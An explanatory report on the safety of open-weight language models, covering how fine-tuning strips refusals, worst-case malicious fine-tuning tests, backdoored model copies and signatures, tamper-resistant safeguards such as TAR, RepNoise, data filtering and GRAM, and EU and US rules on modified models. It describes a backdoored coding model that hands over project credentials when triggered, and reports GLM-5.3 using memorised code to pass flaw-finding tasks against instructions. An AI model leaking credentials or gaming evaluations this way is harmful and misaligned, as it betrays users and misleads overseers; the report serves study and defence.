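Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it benefits when customers think open-weight models are dangerous. Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic was considering a stock market listing at the time. Anthropic's findings on hacking ability still broadly match CAISI's. Its figures for the safeguards have less independent support, though they agree with an earlier CAISI finding. CAISI, which is part of the US standards agency NIST, assessed GLM-5.2 in July and found that it may be harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models (NIST, 2026). It added that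 people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

The security company Irregular also tested the official weights and saw no refusals. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, though the scenarios were not identical.

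Irregular's work also suggests that remembering code may inflate a model's scores for finding flaws. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the code. A model that remembers the original can look for differences, which is easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers told it not to. Memory is less likely to explain the browser flaws in Anthropic's experiment, since nobody had known about them.

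Z.ai argued for publishing the weights because attackers already have many targets, so defenders need good tools too. It said that open-source maintainers and small security teams should not have to depend on a few closed-model companies for access. According to Axios, Z.ai claims that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Anthropic agrees that the model can help defenders, and its own restricted programme had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. The disagreement over whether these benefits justify releasing the weights applies to open-weight models in general.

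### Testing the worst case before release

A developer deciding whether to publish weights learns little from how often the official model refuses, because a downloader can train the refusals away. It is more useful to estimate how dangerous the model could become after someone else fine-tunes it. OpenAI tried to do this before it published gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

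For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the results with two kinds of model:

- OpenAI's o3 was a closed model that the company had judged to be below the "High" level of risk in both fields. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was probably below that level too.
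- DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 were open-weight models that anyone could already download. If gpt-oss did no better than these, publishing it would add little to what an attacker could obtain.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than the other open-weight models, but the difference was not substantial. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

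METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang reviewed the method but didn't repeat the training to check the results. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI showed them a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and acted on about half of their recommendations.

Even a well-run test of this kind can only show that a model can become at least as dangerous as the version tested. Let C(f(W)) be a model's harmful capability after someone applies training method f to its weights W. The developer wants to know the highest value that any outsider could reach:

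C_worst = max C(f(W)), over every method f that an outsider might use

Wallace and colleagues tried a few methods, so their best result may be lower than C_worst but can't be higher. Tests like these can show that a model can be given a dangerous capability, but they can't rule it out, because an untried method might work better.

A better training method can greatly improve a model's performance. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and raised the number of ExploitGym tasks completed in six hours from 39 to 130. A worst-case test run when GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 could therefore have badly underestimated what was possible two months later if it used weaker training. Most downloaders couldn't match Z.ai's training, however. Full fine-tuning of GLM-5.3 would need about 12 TB of memory, by the rule of 16 GB per billion parameters. OpenAI's test may also have overestimated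 what an ordinary criminal could do with gpt-oss, because few criminals have OpenAI's staff and equipment.

The comparison with other models also goes out of date. In 2025, o3 was a reasonable stand-in for a capable model below the "High" level, but open-weight models have since become much better at hacking. A developer repeating the test now would have to compare its model with GLM-5.3, so a model could add little to what is already available and still be far more dangerous than gpt-oss was.

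Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 gives no result for a version fine-tuned for harm. Anthropic's altered copy shows that someone can remove most of the refusals and keep the model's general ability. A worst-case test would also try to make the copy better at hacking, but Kumari describes no such attempt. Z.ai had already trained the model in security tasks, so further training might have added less than it would for a general model. Another possible approach is to make harmful fine-tuning harder, with safeguards that survive it.

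### Altered copies and signatures

People who download a model may not know that someone has altered it. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to give Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. When they ran the model through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, it worked normally until the trigger appeared, then handed over the project's credentials.

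Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor in a model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters. Their method, BadEngram, targets a built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they learned in training.

Testing how a file behaves can't rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored copy can answer every prompt a tester tries exactly as the original would. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore advise companies to check where a file came from before testing what it does, or to "establish provenance before behavior".

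A digital signature makes this check possible. The developer signs the file's hash, as it can for the snapshots on its own machines, and publishes a public key. Anyone can use the key to confirm that their download's hash matches the one the developer signed. The company has to get the public key from a source it trusts. If the key comes from the same page as the file, someone who replaced the file could have replaced the key too. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and Nvidia advise recording its integrity as an open risk.

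Quantisation changes a model's files, so Z.ai's signature on the original GLM-5.3 could not be used to verify any of the 37 quantised versions. Z.ai would have to sign those too. A company that wants a smaller model can download the signed original and compress it itself, or use a quantised version if it trusts whoever made it.

A valid signature also can't show that the original is safe. F5 Labs, a security research group, notes that developers of open-weight models usually don't disclose the training data, so a customer can't tell whether the developer trained in something unwanted. The file format can be dangerous too, because some model files use a format called Pickle, which can run hidden programs as soon as someone loads the file. A signature reduces this risk only if the company trusts the signer.

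Companies therefore need protections that work even if the model has a backdoor. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend human oversight, limits on access, and filters on inputs and outputs, partly because a company can update these faster than anyone can retrain and redistribute a model. In ProjectDiscovery's example, limiting access would have helped most, because a coding model can't leak credentials it can't read.

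## Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

A developer that publishes weights has one chance to protect them. People who download the model can study its safeguards, train against them for as long as their resources allow, and go back to a fresh copy if an attempt fails. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) calls a safeguard durable if changing the weights can't remove it or can do so only with much more difficulty.

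In the notation of worst-case testing, the developer looks for weights W that keep

max C(f(W)), over every method f that costs at most B

as low as possible, where C is harmful capability and B is the attacker's budget. Without a limit on B, the problem has no solution, because an attacker with enough money could train a new model from nothing. The developer also has to keep the model useful. Overwriting the weights with random numbers would protect them perfectly, but nobody would want the result.

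### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

The chance that a model gives harmful help is roughly the product of two others:

P(harmful help) = P(it answers) × P(the answer is correct, if it answers)

Refusal training lowers the first factor, how often the model answers, and leaves the second, how often its answers are correct, almost unchanged. Suppose a model answers 1% of requests about a dangerous subject and would be correct 90% of the time, so it gives harmful help in response to 0.9% of requests. If fine-tuning makes it answer 95% of requests, it gives harmful help in response to 86%. A small amount of training can do this, because every example trains the model to answer and the model already has the facts. In the 2023 tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples were enough.

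Now suppose the model never learned the facts and would answer correctly only 2% of the time. An attacker who makes it willing to answer gets harmful help 1.9% of the time and still has to teach it the subject.

A model that scores poorly on a test may still have the knowledge being tested, and further training can often reveal whether it does. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons without asking for anything hazardous, and guessing scores 25%. Llama 3 8B scored 70.5% on the biology questions. RMU, a method for making a trained model "unlearn" a subject, reduced this to 31.2%. After a range of fine-tuning attacks, the average score rose to 64.9%, so most of the knowledge had evidently remained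 in the model.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make suppression last by attacking the model during its own safety training. Their method, TAR, resembles Booster, which some fine-tuning services could use, but it simulates much longer attacks. The software first disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous text by pushing it towards random values. It then repeats the following cycle 750 times:

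1. It fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. It measures how much of the dangerous knowledge the copy has recovered.
3. It adjusts the original weights in a direction that should make the same attack less successful.
4. It also adjusts them to preserve the model's predictions and internal activity on ordinary text.

How the software measures recovery made a large difference. When the researchers trained the model to give the attacker a high loss, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell quickly. Training for high entropy, which means spreading probability over many possible next tokens, worked better and eventually hindered the simulated attacks from beginning to end.

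The researchers then tried up to 26 attacks on each subject, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the average scores as percentages. The general knowledge score comes from MMLU, excluding topics related to each subject.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, no defence | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 |
| WMDP, TAR | 28.1 | 28.4 | 23.6 |
| WMDP, TAR after attacks | 35.2 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
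| General knowledge, no defence | 67.3 | 68.2 | 68.2 |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7 | 56.5 | 60.7 |

TAR held up far better than RMU in these tests, but general knowledge scores fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, a loss few developers would accept in a commercial model. TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

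Rosati and colleagues also published representation noising, or RepNoise, in 2024. It trains a model so that harmful questions produce near-random noise in every layer. According to Qi and colleagues, its developers reported that a protected Llama 2 model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The developers acknowledged that a high learning rate could break the defence. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, harmful prompts succeeded against a RepNoise model 74.5% of the time after fine-tuning. That model scored 6.2 for conversation, but the comparison doesn't include the same Llama 2 model without RepNoise, so it doesn't show how much the defence reduced its conversational ability.

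Qi and colleagues retested the published TAR and RepNoise models and found that both could fail under conditions almost identical to those of the original tests. They quote TAR's developers as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In a version of the TAR paper that cites Qi and colleagues, the developers claim resistance to only hundreds of steps.

### Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training

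A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the subject. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats.

To build the filter, the researchers used a language model to list the important terms in about 24,000 documents on such subjects. Software then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. The strictest version of the filter discarded every match, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version sent the matches to a small classifier, so that documents on harmless biology could be kept. The researchers used this version only in the last stage of training, and estimate that the classifier needed less than 1% as much computation as training.

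The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred steps. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the models, so the result doesn't show what a much longer attack would achieve.

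The effects of filtering also survived fine-tuning on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pre-training that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on biological threats unchanged. This matters for companies that fine-tune on their own data and could otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

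The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects and at most a minor effect on school and college biology. However, the models were small, and the researchers hadn't trained them to follow instructions or to compete with the best models of their size. Some of the discarded text might also have been useful to a vaccine researcher, since knowledge about dangerous viruses has peaceful uses.

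Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They point out that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person could probably find it too, so the model may not add much. The provider of a hosted service could use this weakness to its advantage by giving trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers and withholding it from everyone else.

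The method also seems to work only for some kinds of harm. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text didn't reliably make models harder to misuse, and sometimes made them easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. They suggest that it can learn to be rude or to agree to harmful requests from almost any text, since neither needs special knowledge. If this is right, filtering can keep a model from learning about a subject but can't teach it to refuse harmful requests.

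The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. This didn't help, and often raised its score on the biological threat questions. They suspect the false documents made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Confining a capability to removable modules

If a developer filters a subject out of the training data, nobody can use the model for that subject. A company that wanted to offer virology to approved laboratories and cybersecurity to approved security firms would have to train a separate model for each. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get all these versions from a single training run. The researchers came mainly from the company AE Studio and worked with Anthropic.

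Their method, GRAM, builds on gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024. In ordinary training, each example can change any weight in the model. Gradient routing uses a label on the example to decide which weights may learn from it. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. The output of that part of the layer is

h_out = core(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + …

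where h_in is the input, each E is a module, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both help to predict the next token. The software always updates the module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time (half in the main experiment), so most of the specialised learning should end up in the module. When the model trains on general text, the software updates the core. In a fifth of these batches it also switches on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and keep everything else.

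Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a relatively rare programming language. They scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.5 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training. By this measure, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out the subject, and general performance stayed close to that of the ordinary model. When in use, the modules enlarged the relevant part of each layer by at most 10%. Filtering took five training runs to produce the five versions compared, while GRAM took one.

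GRAM had a clearer advantage when the researchers removed half the labels. A filter can't remove unlabelled virology text, so the filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were supposed to lack. GRAM scored 0.60, probably because once a module specialises in virology, unlabelled virology text also changes mainly that module.

But a score of 0.60 is far from ignorance. Much of the skill in predicting a virology paper is general English and scientific writing, which the model learns elsewhere. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could help with a dangerous task. They also trained models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between the ordinary and restricted models widened with size. Roland and colleagues explain in their summary that the gap is relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and that larger restricted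 models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones.

To test durability, Roland and colleagues tried to restore each missing subject by training on about 0.5 million tokens of text, some 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while MaxEnt, an unlearning method, lost most of its effect. The researchers say the test models a limited attacker, and they expect that more training would recover some of the capability.

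AE Studio's newsletter makes a stronger claim. It says that Judd Rosenblatt, one of the paper's authors, argued in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article that a GRAM model behaved as if it had never learned the dangerous information, even after attackers tried to train it back in. Rosenblatt wants an American developer to build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove the dangerous capabilities before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more cautious in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, citing the research as an example of methods that "may be promising".

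A developer that only wants to publish a model without virology may not need GRAM, since it could filter the data and train once. It could then train a LoRA adapter on virology and keep the adapter for approved users. This approach did about as well as GRAM in the main comparison, but less well when the researchers switched on several adapters together. GRAM is more useful to a developer that wants many combinations or has poorly labelled data. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

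### Measuring durability

Qi and colleagues compare evaluating these safeguards to rating a safe. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning should be just as specific about the attacker's data, training budget and methods, since it could otherwise mean 500 training steps or 10,000.

Training is partly random, so safeguards need to be tested over repeated runs. RepNoise's original tests always presented the attacker's examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues used the same model, data and settings but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. They found that chance alone could make the defence fail. Suppose an attack works in 20% of runs. A tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing the defence succeed, but an attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of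 breaking the defence at least once.

Averages can hide the same problem. TAR's average score of 35.2% on biology after 26 attacks could mean that every attack reached about that score, or that 24 attacks reached about 32% and two recovered the full 70.5%. An attacker can try every attack and keep the best result, so a tester needs to report the worst case as well as the average.

Qi and colleagues also got different results when they ran the same attack with different training software, slightly changed its settings or reworded the format of the test questions. An unfamiliar format can make a model appear ignorant, and questions with guessable answers can make it appear knowledgeable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the public WMDP biology questions, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second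 test, models judged each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models scored no better than guessing.

The testers should also know how the defence works and try to defeat it, since an attacker can read the paper that describes it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that recent defences, including TAR, could fail against simple attacks of a kind they were not designed to resist. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is only a partial measure of durability. Li and colleagues report in their survey of fine-tuning security that a defence built for one stage of the process rarely worked against attacks at another.

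Few developers seem to have applied such standards to their own releases. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that public disclosures didn't suggest that leading open-weight developers had rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, published soon afterwards, was an exception.

### What it costs to remove a safeguard

The need for computing power does little to stop attackers. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, that attack would cost about $100, and one ten times as long would cost about $1,000. The researchers note that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run thousands more.

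The researchers think good training data may be a bigger obstacle. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they estimate that data for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. The WMDP datasets contain fairly harmless material, and dangerous data might be harder to assemble. But nobody has established how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be. An attacker who found suitable papers already collected would pay much less.

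Only one person may need to remove a safeguard, since anyone can use the altered model once someone publishes it. Making removal difficult therefore protects the public only if the few people with the resources to try it fail or keep the result to themselves.

This makes durability most valuable for harms that depend on rare expertise, such as biological weapons. A person without scientific training would struggle to create the data or judge whether it was correct. A specialist could do so more easily but would need the model's help less. A government with its own laboratories could easily afford $200,000. Delay also has some value if it gives people time to develop vaccines or improve security.

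Filtering seems less likely to protect against hacking. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily, and finding flaws in software overlaps with fixing them. Filtering the pre-training data also can't remove what a model learns later, such as what GLM-5.3 learned by practising security tasks. Other people can build such tasks without paying an expert to write the answers, because software can grade them automatically.

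For many everyday harms, such as abusive messages or simple scams, the model needs little specialist knowledge, so an attacker only has to make it willing to help. None of the three approaches has made that difficult. Even a safeguard that is hard to remove won't stop an attacker who can download a similar model that has the knowledge the protected one lacks.

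## Who is legally responsible for a modified model

When one company builds a model and another modifies it, the law has to make clear which of them must document it, test it and take legal responsibility for it. The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the "provider", the person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify when the person or organisation fine-tuning it becomes a provider.

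The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, address this gap. The Commission's page for them listed no revision as of May 2026. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### The one-third rule

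The European Commission (2025) uses the term "downstream modifier" for someone other than the original provider who changes a general-purpose model. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The main sign of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

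The usual estimate of training compute, in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, every parameter is used in about two operations in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The table applies the formula to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
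| Fine-tuning by a customer | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The threshold is 500,000 times the computation used in the customer's run. LoRA widens this gap because it needs only about two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. A modifier using LoRA could train on about 7.5 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold.

Modifiers don't always know how much compute the original developer used, but they can sometimes estimate it from the hardware. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. If those chips ran at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is about 10²⁴.

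If a modifier can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. The lower threshold would apply to the 70-billion-parameter model, unless the Commission had classified it as a systemic risk for other reasons. This would reduce the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 79 billion. Ordinary fine-tuning would still be thousands of times below it, but a company planning a very large run would have a reason to find out how much compute was used to train its base model.

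### What changes for the modifier

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document the modification, including any new training data, but not the whole model. The modifier's copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the added data. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

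With a fine-tuning service, it isn't obvious who has modified the model. The Commission decides case by case and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. A law firm that sends its letters to a service for fine-tuning never holds the weights, so the service might count as the modifier. If the firm instead downloaded an open-weight model and trained it on the same letters, the firm would clearly be the modifier.

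### The original provider's own updates

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original provider. Everything that provider does to a model after starting its main pre-training run counts as part of the same model's life cycle. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), an analysis by an American law firm, confirms that this includes fine-tuning and that only downstream actors can cross the threshold.

An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic therefore wouldn't create a new model. It seems the training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 wouldn't either, although it made the model much better at hacking. The developer still has to keep the model's documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, assess that risk throughout the model's life.

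According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), an earlier draft that the Commission's AI Office proposed in April 2025 was stricter. It would have treated any model modified with more than a third of 10²² FLOP as a new model, even if the original provider made the modification. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold would have been about 8 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

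### Whether computing power tracks risk

The Commission set the threshold high partly because it expects a modification of that size to change a model in ways the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee. It also wants most companies to be able to build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. It acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking".

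The threshold is relative so that the rule treats large and small models equally, since training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. But the original compute also depends on how long the developer trained the model. Suppose two models each have 70 billion parameters, but one was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the other on 15 trillion. A modifier who trains either model on 1 trillion more tokens becomes the provider of the first but not of the second.

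A more serious objection is that some of the most dangerous changes require little data or compute. Fine-tuning on ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Even the longer attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models used only about 1/600 as much data as a third of the original training set. Removing safeguards from a capable model can increase the risk far more than teaching it a new language, even if the language training uses a thousand times the compute.

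Compute is still a reasonable sign that someone has added broad new abilities, and a company can calculate it before training starts, but it doesn't reliably show whether someone has removed a safeguard. The guidelines leave some room to count removing a safeguard, because the test is whether the change is significant and the one-third figure is only "indicative". However, the European Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, and a company that stays below that threshold could reasonably rely on this.

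### Changes below the threshold

Nearly all fine-tuning falls below the threshold, and neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must then ensure that the modified model complies. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the original provider remains responsible. A likely exception is a modifier that puts the model on the market under its own name.

The Act doesn't require anyone who modifies a model to tell the original provider anything. Orrick suggests that providers use contracts to make customers report modifications, allow audits and cover any resulting fines. A provider can negotiate these terms with a business customer, but it has much less control over people who download the model from a public page, and it may never learn who they are.

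It's also unclear whether small modifications add up. If a company uses 20% of the original compute in spring and another 20% in autumn, it has used 40% in total, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running count. If two unconnected companies use 20% each, neither has crossed the threshold, although the final model has had the same amount of extra training.

### High-risk systems under Article 25

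The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products people build around models. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants and grading students, or if it is a safety component in certain regulated products. Under Article 25, someone takes on a provider's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system or changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

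A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the legal requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through several examples. The paper is part of a series supported by companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in how regulators assign responsibility for modified models.

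| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A retailer takes a tool for screening job applicants, uses it to choose staff for promotion, and adds staff records and video analysis | Probably a substantial modification |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the past year's applications | Unclear, unless the original assessment allowed for it |
| The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer one | Depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it |
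| A company builds a tool that uses a general chatbot to rank CVs | The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system |
| Personnel staff use a general chatbot to summarise CVs | Unclear |

Duties under Article 25 depend on what a system is for and whether it still meets the requirements, so changing the context in which a system is used can matter as much as changing its weights. The company that ranks CVs with a chatbot only sends a prompt and the CVs through an API, but it takes on more duties than a company that fine-tunes a model on a billion tokens to write marketing copy.

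Changing one system can also create risks in another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise an alarm if they get worse afterwards. The second system adjusts its alarm threshold based on the first system's scores. If the first vendor recalibrates its model on a different group of patients, the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The vendor's update might also fall within its approved plan, in which case it wouldn't count as a substantial modification.

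In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. It had published draft guidance on high-risk classification in May. Mondaq reports that, under the draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose.

### Open-source exemptions

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence can avoid three duties: keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, because publishing weights reveals little about the data. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has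 the capabilities that create this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A model qualifies for the exemptions only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it without paying. The Commission doesn't accept licences that allow only research or that require very popular services to get extra permission. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get such permission, so Llama 4 doesn't qualify even though its weights are published. The gpt-oss models' Apache 2.0 licence has no such requirement.

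A licence can still include safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to the public, as long as the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate unfairly. The Commission hasn't defined exactly which terms qualify. Orrick warns that a developer who adds the reporting and audit terms recommended for commercial customers could lose the exemptions.

### When the EU rules apply

The rules for models and systems apply from different dates. According to Mondaq, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026 to allow time for technical standards.

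| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as employment and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk safety components in regulated products |

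Modifying an older AI system or model can affect when it must comply. High-risk systems already in service when the rules begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities may face different deadlines. For older general-purpose models, Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that the guidelines only partly settle whether a modification ends the extra time these models have to comply.

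Enforcement is at an early stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims such as those about compute use. The one-third rule has the same weakness, because normally only the modifier would know how much compute it had used.

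### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it briefly doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much compute that person has used or intends to use.

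A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether an update to a model's personality would qualify. The developer must also tell the state if someone steals a frontier model's weights or alters them without permission, and this leads to death or injury.

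The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, if the computing for that training cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

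An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, addressed fine-tuning more directly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Anyone who fine-tuned a model covered by the bill using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. This compute threshold was a fixed number, but it equalled 30% of the 10²⁶ operations that defined a covered model, which is close to the EU's fraction.

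Below that threshold, SB 1047 treated the altered model as a "derivative" of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to stop both its own model and derivatives from causing or enabling critical harms such as mass casualties. The bill therefore assigned responsibility in a case the EU guidelines don't address, but it would have required developers to guard against changes made by people they didn't know. SB 53 has no equivalent duty.

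### What licences can require

A developer can also set conditions through its licence. Apache 2.0 has few conditions for people who distribute a modified model. They must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark the files they changed. Under the Llama 4 licence, anyone who distributes a model built on Llama must also put "Llama" at the start of its name and follow Meta's acceptable use policy. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires large companies that offer the model to undergo a security review.

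To enforce a licence, the developer has to discover the breach and, if it wants to sue, identify who was responsible. It can also end the licence or ask a hosting site to remove an upload. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model in March 2023, Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, which took down a tool for downloading them, but the weights continued to circulate on file-sharing networks.

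Copyright may be a weak basis for such claims. It generally protects works created by people, but a training algorithm sets a model's weights, and courts haven't settled whether weights qualify. A breach-of-contract claim avoids that problem, but a contract usually binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who got the weights from a friend might not have. The provider of a closed model can avoid these difficulties by closing the customer's account.

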